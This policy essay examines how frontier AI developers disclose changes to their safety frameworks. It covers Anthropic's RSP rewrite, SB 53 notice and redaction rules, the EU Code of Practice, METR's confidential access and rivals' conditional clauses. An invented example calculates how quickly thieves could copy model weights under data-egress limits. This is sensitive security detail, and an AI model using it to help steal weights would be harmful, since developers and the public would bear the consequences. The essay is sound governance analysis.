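The comparison fails mainly because the nuclear regulator has its own standards for judging a change. Federal rules set sixteen planning standards for a power plant's emergency plan and define a reduction in effectiveness as a loss of capability to perform an emergency planning function. California leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the developer, so an official would often have only the previous version to compare a weaker one with. Licence amendments can also take months, which is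 tolerable for a power plant but hardly workable for a company that revises its framework every five weeks. The nuclear rule also requires permission, while advocates of advance notice ask only for time to object.

Company codes of ethics resemble safety frameworks more closely, because companies write them for themselves. Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, which American public companies use to report significant events, covers changes to the code for their most senior executive and financial officers. The company must disclose the date and nature of an amendment within four business days, on the form or on its website, but it can leave out technical and administrative edits.

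Item 5.05 doesn't support advance notice, since the four days begin after the change, and it treats stricter and looser codes alike. But the AI rules could copy its requirement that companies also disclose waivers. Enron's board had waived the company's code of conduct so that its finance chief could run partnerships that did business with Enron, and Congress required disclosure of waivers after the company collapsed. Failing to act within a reasonable time on a known, material departure from the code also counts as a waiver. An AI developer that exempts one model from its policy weakens its commitment in that case, just as it would by editing the text.

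The rule on ethics codes protects investors, who can sell their shares or sue when they learn that a company has relaxed its standards. A person harmed by a dangerous model may have no dealings with the developer and no way to withdraw. A four-day delay in notice is therefore more serious when a developer changes its safety framework, at least if it releases a model during those four days.

US rules on medical devices suggest a way to make some changes quickly without surprising anyone. The manufacturer of an AI device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without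 a new submission for each one.

In a safety framework, a developer could similarly state in advance that it will replace a test with a newer one if the newer test catches at least as many dangerous capabilities on a set of known cases. It could then switch immediately, because the public would already have had a chance to object to the condition. Developers already do something like this when they say they may relax a safeguard in response to a rival's conduct, although no outside body has authorised those conditions.

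But the FDA reviews a plan for a particular device with a defined use, such as detecting a condition on a scan, and the manufacturer can measure whether each modification keeps the device accurate. A safety framework has to cover models that do not exist yet. Anthropic needed three attempts to word a single threshold, so a developer is unlikely to foresee most of the changes it will want to make. Pre-agreed changes could work for routine matters such as replacing tests or adjusting schedules, but they would be much less useful when a developer decides to give up a commitment, which is when outsiders most need warning.

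### A model notice

A useful notice can be very short. The example below shows how Anthropic might have announced the change to its own promise about notice a month before it took effect. Both quotations and the effective date are real, but the reason, the publication date and the comment period are invented.

| | Notice of a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|
| Commitment | How we announce changes to this policy (section 7.1, item 7; section 4, item 7 in the new version) |
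| Old text | "We will update the public version of the RSP before any changes take effect" |
| New text | "we will publicly share the updated version prior to or on its effective date" |
| Direction | Weaker. We may now publish a change on the day it takes effect. |
| Reason | We sometimes need to adopt a revision as soon as the board approves it. |
| Published | 25 January 2026, with comments open until 14 February |
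| Effective date | 24 February 2026 |

A reader can check the two quotations against the full documents and dispute the label or the reason. If the company needs to move quickly only when it is strengthening the policy, the stated reason doesn't explain why the new wording also covers weakenings. A commenter could have proposed wording that covered only strengthenings before 24 February, and Anthropic could have adopted it without reversing anything.

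Larger revisions would need longer notices. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0, so a complete list would run to many pages. The developer could make the notice manageable by listing the weakened commitments first, since those are the changes that would have to wait for comments.

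## The case for revising first and explaining afterwards

Developers write safety frameworks before anyone fully understands the risks, and they argue that they need to correct these frameworks as soon as they learn something new. On this view, a company should make the change, publish the new text with its reasons, and let people judge the result. Requiring more than this would keep bad rules in force for longer and encourage companies to promise less in the first place.

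### Rules for risks that nobody has seen yet

When OpenAI announced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it again called the framework a "living document". It said it had changed its testing rules because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needed tests it could run more often. A rule that required testing only after a major training run would have missed some of those improvements.

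Anthropic makes a similar point about its first policy, from September 2023. Language models were essentially chat programs then, but by February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and use computers. Anthropic had also expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. Instead, it found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

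The AI policy writer Dean Ball applies this reasoning to the law. Gallagher reports his argument that not prescribing what a framework must say is arguably a strength of SB 53, because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Although she is a critic of the companies, Gallagher thinks he is probably right that policymakers should not write the technical standards. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it likewise preferred disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier bill.

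These are good reasons to let companies change their frameworks quickly, but they don't justify announcing a change late. A company that has settled on a new text can publish it the same day, as Anthropic did with version 3.0. The disagreement with supporters of advance notice is about whether a company should have to wait before making a change.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Version 3.0 is the most important case for the flexible view because in it Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In May 2025, Anthropic had activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which is mainly meant to stop models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, but it had left the higher levels largely undefined.

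Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Test results were too ambiguous to persuade others that the risks were high, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that it would easily comply, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher.

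Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements in that time without a pause, potentially for years, or restrictions with a similar effect. He thought pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

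Karnofsky also thinks the old rules sometimes misdirected effort. Staff concentrated on a few prominent security measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to steal a model. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

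The old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which he calls a partial success. This required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he is unsure whether the goal was worth all that effort. He concludes that a public promise works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and that the requirements for the higher levels were not close to achievable.

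Some readers objected that Anthropic had encouraged people to treat the policy as firmer than this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he argued for dropping. Karnofsky may still be right that the old rules were bad, but the employees' assurances make it more important to tell people plainly when such a commitment ends.

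### Explanation as a restraint

The best evidence that explaining afterwards can restrain a company comes from Anthropic's experience with its published report on ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues later considered changing a safeguard or exempting a customer, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. He thinks this generally discouraged changes that increased risk, without ruling out any particular change. This is one insider's recollection, and he favours the approach, but the mechanism is plausible.

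Revising first and explaining afterwards only works if the explanation is sure to come and outsiders can check it. Karnofsky relies on a similar mechanism for the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which replaced some of the old requirements. He expects staff to take the goals seriously because missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. Outsiders can only embarrass a company over a missed goal if they hear about it, so his case for looser promises depends on prompt notice when the company drops one.

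His account also weakens the argument that there was no time for public comment on version 3.0. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and people gave private feedback on previews of the new policy. He wishes the process had gone much faster, because the old rules were distorting the company's work every day. Even so, Anthropic could have invited public comments for a month while it collected private ones, perhaps without delaying the policy.

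Karnofsky's main complaint is that people presume loosening a commitment is bad instead of judging the change on its merits. He accepts that revising a policy should involve some friction, though less than this revision did. It is reasonable to ask people to judge a change on its merits, but they can only do that if they know what the change is.

### Whether duties on revision weaken promises

A duty to give notice could lead companies to promise less, because it makes every retreat visible and retreating from an ambitious promise looks worse than retreating from a modest one. The most direct support for this comes from Karnofsky, who writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had thought about revisions the way many of the policy's critics do.

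Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents allow a rough test of the claim. California requires the companies to announce and justify changes to these documents, so if the claim is right, the documents should contain weaker promises than the companies' voluntary frameworks.

Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance document have corresponding thresholds for AI that can automate AI research. In the voluntary policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic says that for models at this threshold it will, among other things, collect and analyse logs of all its critical AI development and publish risk reports that at least one independent outside expert has reviewed. Gallagher says that the compliance document attaches no binding safeguards to any of its risk levels. If so, Anthropic could skip the outside review without breaking a promise in its legal framework. However,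 some of the voluntary measures are also not binding, because they are Roadmap goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

OpenAI's rule for its most dangerous models differs in a similar way. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model at the Critical threshold during development as well as before release. OpenAI's compliance document describes a top tier for cyberattacks that closely resembles Critical, but the rule that follows is mainly about release. If a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy it until further safeguards reduce that risk. A model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", but the document does not specify what happens to the development of any other model. OpenAI's clear duty to protect Astra during development therefore came from the voluntary framework, and OpenAI could drop it without editing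 the document that California's 30-day rule covers.

The compliance documents are stronger than the voluntary policies in a few places. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories in its compliance document. It describes this work as exploratory and sets no tiers for it. Zhu reports that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to its compliance document when it rewrote its voluntary policy, and that its announcement never mentioned the connection.

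The compliance documents are weaker on the central question of what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous, but the notice duty is probably not the main reason. A cautious lawyer would worry much more about the fine California can impose if a company falls short of a "must" in its framework. Changing the word later requires only a new text and a justification.

Frameworks were also vague before California's duty began. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an assessment that scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Conversely, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised advance notice of changes and still included the commitment to pause. The prospect of giving notice did not stop the company from making that commitment, though the promise of notice may have been easier to make because no regulator could enforce it.

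The record since January 2026 shows no obvious decline in what companies promise. Zhu traced eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in the three revisions from before SB 53 took effect, and 72% in the five from afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to settle the matter, and most concern voluntary documents.

Microsoft is the clearest example of a company weakening a commitment to match the law. When it made its framework reviews less frequent, it said in its change log that it was aligning with "regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require only a yearly review, so the company apparently treated the legal minimum as sufficient. This is a drawback of setting a low minimum, and Microsoft would have had the same incentive if no law required notice.

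### Two documents and two sets of dates

When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the framework was for complying with SB 53 and other regulations. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it. Anyone tracking Anthropic's commitments therefore has to follow both documents.

| Date in 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) |
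|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0, a complete rewrite | |
| 2 March | | Version 1.1 revises the risk tiers in all four categories |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 clarifies the threshold for automated AI research | |
| 29 April | Version 3.2 | |
| 26 May | Version 3.3 | |
| 8 June | | Version 1.2 revises the thresholds for automated AI research and new chemical or biological weapons, and updates terminology to match versions 3.1 and 3.2 |
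| 8 July | Version 3.4 revises the threshold for automated AI research again | |
| 24 July | | Version 2 adopts the threshold from version 3.4 |

Anthropic updated its compliance document to match version 3.1 of its voluntary policy after 67 days and version 3.2 after 40. Both gaps are longer than California's 30 days, but neither is in itself a breach of the notice duty, because the duty applies to the framework that a company maintains under SB 53. The 30 days therefore begin when Anthropic changes the compliance document. Until 8 June, Anthropic was still legally required to follow the older wording in that document. If a model had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, Anthropic would have had to treat it as dangerous under the compliance document but not under the voluntary policy.

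More seriously, a company can therefore weaken its voluntary framework without giving any legal notice. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would ensure that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later it openly gave up its commitment to pause, with a long announcement and Karnofsky's post. But if Gallagher's description of the compliance document is right, that document contained no matching promise that needed changing. In that case Anthropic chose to be open, and another company might not.

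OpenAI named only its compliance document as its framework under California law, so the more natural reading is probably that revising the Preparedness Framework does not change the legal framework. An attorney general could still argue that a material change to one appendix of the Preparedness Framework also changes the legal framework. In the compliance document, OpenAI says the two documents "together" describe its practices, and it refers readers to that appendix for details of how it approves releases.

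Both companies promise slightly more than California requires when they change the compliance documents themselves. Each commits to publishing a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of a material update. But a changelog is of limited use without the earlier texts, which Anthropic has withdrawn. In the entry for 2 March, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic says only that it revised its risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments" and introduced early tiers for harmful manipulation. Readers cannot tell from this whether the revision made a given tier easier or harder for a model to reach.

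Nobody can check an explanation against a text that is no longer available, which is a serious problem for the view that companies can explain changes afterwards. Anthropic could easily fix this by hosting the old versions of its compliance document, as it already does for its voluntary policy. Doing so would not delay a revision.

### Whether the law should set a minimum

Because the compliance documents are thin, critics conclude that the law should specify in more detail what a framework must contain. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance document, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with. Better notice would not help much either, since a company that has promised little will not have much to announce when it changes its policy.

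Verification is also weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 binds companies to their own commitments but includes no systematic way to check compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Developers do not reject all minimum standards. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* calls for minimum standards that leave room for practices to develop. In June 2026, the company proposed more demanding rules, under which developers would have to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish the findings and answer to a government agency with authority to act (Anthropic, 2026). Karnofsky favours a system inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which a developer would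 have to make the case that its model is safe but could choose how to do so.

Without such a law, Karnofsky relies on competition. He admits that nothing in Anthropic's policy forces a company that copies it to publish good risk reports. He hopes that outsiders will compare the reports and that companies with poor ones will feel pressure to improve. He also concedes that this pressure depends on how much people worry about AI risks, so it might fail where public attention is low.

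The details of a minimum matter more than a company's agreement in principle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized the uneven detail in a governance proposal that OpenAI published around the same time as Anthropic's. It found the proposal clearest on preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law, and much less clear on risk thresholds, methods of measurement and the bodies that would assess companies. If Congress adopted the clear parts first, companies could lose their state duties before anyone had written the federal ones.

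Gallagher describes a compromise proposed by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what regulation should achieve, and competing private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, would develop the technical methods. This would meet Ball's objection to policymakers writing technical standards without leaving that work to the companies that have to follow them. No such institution exists yet, so the proposal cannot fix the current documents.

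A simpler rule could also work within the existing state laws. Legislators could require a developer to state what it will do when a model crosses each threshold in its framework, but let the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI's compliance document would then have to include its plans for protecting a dangerous model during development. The company could still change those plans as soon as it found better ones, but would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days.

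## The case for telling regulators in confidence

Some changes to a safety framework are hard to explain publicly without revealing information that people could misuse. If a developer tightens a biological test because its model gave good advice on growing a pathogen, publishing the real reason would reveal what the model can do. Supporters of confidential notice would give a regulator the full explanation straight away and the public a shorter version, either at the same time or later.

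### Who should receive what

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a detailed version of this idea in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Under their scheme, developers tell only governments how they build and deploy a model, including its architecture, training data and computing power. They share information about test results, incidents and safeguards with governments, other participating developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. The scheme has no separate channel to the general public.

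The proposal is mainly about reporting on models, but many changes to a safety framework would fit its category for safeguards. That category includes security standards, review processes and cases where a developer did not adopt its own procedures. A developer that changed its encryption rules would therefore tell its rivals as well as the government. It would tell only the government about known vulnerabilities in its systems or the locations of its data centres.

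Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A technique that makes a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more useful, so it is unclear whether rivals should see it.

Governments had already moved in this direction. In October 2023, the British government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* suggested that developers give different levels of detail to governments, other developers, outside experts and the public. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry them out, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share any details they withhold from the public with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

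The Seoul clause lets each company weigh for itself whether to withhold information. It sets no deadline and does not require a company to tell the public that it has withheld anything.

### What a notice can reveal

A notice of a changed policy can reveal up to five different things, and they need different kinds of protection.

| What the notice reveals | Who could exploit it | What would protect it |
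|---|---|---|
| The rule | Usually nobody | The developer can normally publish it in full |
| The reason for the change | Rivals, if it reveals research plans | A summary |
| The test result behind it | People looking for a model that can help them do harm | Delay until safeguards are ready, then a summary without the method |
| A security control | Thieves and foreign intelligence agencies | Redaction of exact settings and locations |
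| That an unreleased model is near a threshold | Rivals, investors and thieves | Delay |

The rule itself has the strongest case for publication, because people rely on it and knowing it seldom helps an attacker. For example, a terrorist gains little from learning that outside experts must test each model. If a rule contains an exact security setting, the developer can remove the setting and publish the rest.

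Developers may also want to hide a reason because it is embarrassing or could help someone sue them. Kolt and colleagues list reputational damage and legal liability among the obstacles to reporting, and suggest that lawmakers protect companies from liability for what they report. That would be a reasonable way to get candid reports to a regulator. But information isn't dangerous for the public to know just because it could embarrass a developer or lead to a lawsuit.

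Test results need more care because a finding such as "The model helped beginners plan a dangerous experiment" is useful to someone choosing which model to misuse, at least until the safeguards work. Delaying publication until then would help. After release, anybody can try the model, so hiding the overall result does less to prevent misuse, but the questions that produced the best answers could remain dangerous for years.

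### When the date is a secret

A notice can give away a commercial secret even if the developer redacts its entire reason for the change. Suppose a developer loosens its rule on AI that automates research after leaving it unchanged for a year. Rivals could guess that it has a model close to the threshold and plans to release it soon, and they might bring forward a release of their own. Customers might wait for the new model instead of buying the current one, and thieves would learn that the company had something worth stealing.

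The date could also matter to investors. In early November 2026, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Once a company's shares trade publicly, someone who learns early of a policy change that hints at a powerful new model could profit by trading on that knowledge.

Redaction cannot hide the date of a change, because publishing the notice reveals it. The developer could instead send each revision to the regulator on the day of adoption and publish all revisions on a fixed schedule, for example every four weeks. Outsiders would then learn less from the timing of any one change, and the developer could still meet California's deadline.

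Kolt and colleagues leave open whether developers should report a fixed number of days before or after releasing a model, or when it reaches a certain level of capability or risk. If rivals receive the reports, the second option has the same weakness as an unscheduled notice, because they would learn from a report's arrival that a model had reached that level.

Companies can sometimes reveal this secret without much harm. OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, then placed the model at that level more than three weeks later. A company that frequently revises its policy also reveals less each time, since rivals can't assume that every change means a new model.

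### What developers may redact

California lets a developer redact the documents it publishes under SB 53, including a modified framework and its justification. The redactions must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or U.S. national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of the redactions in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

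Trade secrets are probably the easiest of these grounds to apply too broadly. California's general trade secret law defines one, roughly, as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A new way of testing a model could qualify, but a commitment to the public should not, because a company can hardly make a promise to people while keeping it secret from them.

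A developer could also avoid the duty to describe a redaction clearly by arguing that a clear description would reveal the secret. Readers might then get little more than the word "cybersecurity", and nobody outside the company has to approve the redaction first.

SB 53 does not give regulators the full text in confidence. The developer keeps the unredacted copy for five years, while the attorney general sees the same redacted version as the public and would have to demand the rest, for example by subpoena. The law doesn't specify when the five years begin. If they run from publication, an official investigating a change in the sixth year might find that the company had deleted the only complete copy.

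The EU Code of Practice is much closer to what supporters of confidential notice want. The AI Office gets unredacted access to the updated framework, and the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it learns this way. The public gets at most a summary, which can leave out details if publishing them would weaken the developer's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

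But unlike California law, the Code does not require developers to describe and justify what they remove. A European reader may therefore see a summary with no sign that anything was removed. In California, readers know that something is missing, but the regulator does not automatically receive the removed text. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to send the full text to the regulator and mark every removal in the public copy. This would take little extra work, since a developer that redacts must already prepare both versions.

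### A redacted notice

A developer may need to remove very little, as an invented example shows. A developer limits how much data can leave the computer clusters that store its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Thieves who broke in would have to copy the weights out slowly, giving staff time to notice. On 1 June the developer raises the limit for one cluster.

| | Full notice to the regulator | Published notice |
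|---|---|---|
| Old rule | At most 50 gigabytes a day may leave any cluster that stores weights | We limit the data that may leave any cluster that stores weights |
| New rule | The limit is 200 gigabytes a day for cluster C and 50 elsewhere | We have raised the limit for one cluster and kept it the same elsewhere |
| Direction | Weaker | Weaker |
| Reason | Researchers at cluster C need to send training records to a second site | Researchers need to move more data between sites |
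| Test result | In an exercise, staff took six days to notice a simulated theft | [Redacted] |
| New safeguard | Two employees must approve any transfer above 20 gigabytes | Two employees must approve large transfers |
| Redactions | None | We removed the limits, the name of the cluster, the size that triggers approval and the result of a security exercise. A thief could use them to avoid detection. |

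The regulator, unlike the public, can calculate how much of the weights thieves could copy before staff noticed. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, thieves who stayed within the limit would have needed 40 days to copy them before the change and would need ten after it. In the six days staff took to notice the exercise, thieves could have copied 15% of the weights under the old limit and 60% under the new one. The regulator might reasonably ask for faster detection before accepting the higher limit.

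The public still learns that the protection became weaker and what the developer added to make up for it. An outside security expert could ask the regulator whether it had checked the figures. A notice that read "we have updated our network controls (details redacted for cybersecurity)" would keep the same figures secret, but outsiders couldn't tell from it that the protection had become weaker, so they wouldn't know to ask.

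Thieves can learn even from the careful version that one cluster has become easier to steal from. If the developer needed the higher limit for only two weeks, it could publish after the limit had returned to normal and still do so within 30 days. For a permanent change, the risk from that hint seems small compared with the risk of hiding a weaker safeguard indefinitely.

### Can regulators be trusted with it?

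Kolt and colleagues think a government body that receives this information must be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it, and stay independent. They describe this combination as a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop.

Staffing may be less of a problem for policy changes than for tests of models. A small office could read every revision, even if they came as often as in early 2026. Judging the figures in the example is harder and requires a security engineer. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having raised money for them. Public agencies will compete for the same people. Governments could divide the work by sending security changes to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency, as Kolt and colleagues suggest.

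That division would also limit leaks, since no office would hold everything. A single archive of every developer's unpublished security settings would be a very attractive target for theft, and an official could also leak its contents. METR deals with this risk on a small scale. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames, even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. They also make a separate copy of their code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. A regulator could go further and inspect the most sensitive settings at the developer's office without taking a copy.

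Capture is harder to prevent. Officials who depend on companies to explain the technology may adopt the companies' view of it, or avoid criticism that could lose them access. Outside evaluators have already felt this pressure. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they worried that a harsh report could deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that this worry had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

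A regulator with a legal right to information has less reason to be lenient, because the company cannot respond by withholding it. But governments can give up that right. Kolt and colleagues based their proposal partly on President Biden's executive order requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than a year after they published the proposal.

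The most serious objection to confidential notice is that the public cannot tell whether it works. If a regulator misses a dangerous weakening of a safety policy, outsiders cannot catch the mistake. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* accepts part of the case for confidential notice, calling for biosecurity experts and officials to be told immediately when a model can help with biological weapons. But it argues that without binding rules, transparency is the only viable check on the companies, because it lets outside experts find flaws that even a well-meaning company has missed.

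### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic tried a partial answer to this objection by giving an outside group access to confidential material and the right to publish its own conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

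Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

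News reports disagree about whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that Anthropic can redact these subjects from METR's reports. According to NDTV, METR cannot see them, and Infobae also says that Anthropic's employees may not share them. If NDTV and Infobae are right, METR cannot judge whether the company has good reasons for keeping them secret.

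The terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that when METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. The terms are also better than what Anthropic was offering shortly before. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators who are new to working with it.

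By early December 2026, METR did not appear to have published an assessment under the new terms. But it had published several reviews under other agreements with Anthropic, which give some idea of how redaction works in practice.

- In October 2025, METR (2025) compared the full and public drafts of an Anthropic risk report. It concluded that the redactions were justified on balance.
- In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed a section of another report for METR. Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing.
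- In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic had the power to block the review by Jurkovic and his colleagues, who worked only from the company's internal risk report, but removed nothing. It removed a great deal from the review by the November team, which had the deepest access and had interviewed staff and received internal data over about eleven weeks. A reviewer who sees more confidential information has more to leave out, so the contract alone is a poor guide to how much the public will learn.

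Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. This safety reason is plausible, but a company would also want to keep this information from its rivals for commercial reasons, as McCandlish acknowledged. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions.

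METR's access still gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

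This difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR read the private report and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Someone who had read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

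Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that six people could not audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR is inside Anthropic by invitation and cannot order the company to do anything.

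Checking notices of policy changes would be more manageable for a team this size. METR could compare the full old and new texts, confirm that the public notice listed every material change, and say whether any redaction concealed a weaker commitment. It could start with the rules on redaction, which Anthropic had recently changed, and say whether the new rules let the company hide more.

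## Whether rivals should be told

A public notice reaches a developer's rivals at the same time as everyone else. The question of telling them separately arises when the public notice is late, or when the developer has removed details that a competitor would need. Telling rivals is riskier than telling a regulator, because a rival can respond to a weaker rule by weakening its own.

### How developers use each other's frameworks

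Developers already read each other's frameworks closely. In the footnotes to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which risks to track. Good practices can spread this way without private contact between companies.

One company's safeguards also do less good if others have none. If a model refuses to help with cyberattacks while an equally capable model from another company complies, attackers will use the second. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it expects its measures to protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It recommends a very high level of security for AI that could fully automate the work of its research teams, but stresses that the whole field must adopt that level.

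Safeguards take time and money, so developers also worry about falling behind. A developer can judge a new model against a fixed standard or by how much risk it adds to the risk other companies' models already pose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, notes that a fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Measuring only the added risk removes that disadvantage, but it makes each company's standard depend on what the others do.

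### The conditional clauses compared

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and may then lower its own safeguards in that area if it meets three conditions. The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment". It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

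The framework sets no deadline for the public acknowledgement. But in the blog post that introduced the clause, OpenAI listed the acknowledgement among the things it would do "first", which suggests that OpenAI meant to do so before reducing any safeguards. Neither text requires OpenAI to name the rival or list the safeguards it has reduced.

Another part of the framework lets OpenAI take rivals into account without meeting these conditions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of the safeguards on other companies' models. The group could accept a weaker safeguard because similar models are already available, and treat this as an ordinary release decision that needs no announcement. The wording allows this reading, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would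 adopt it.

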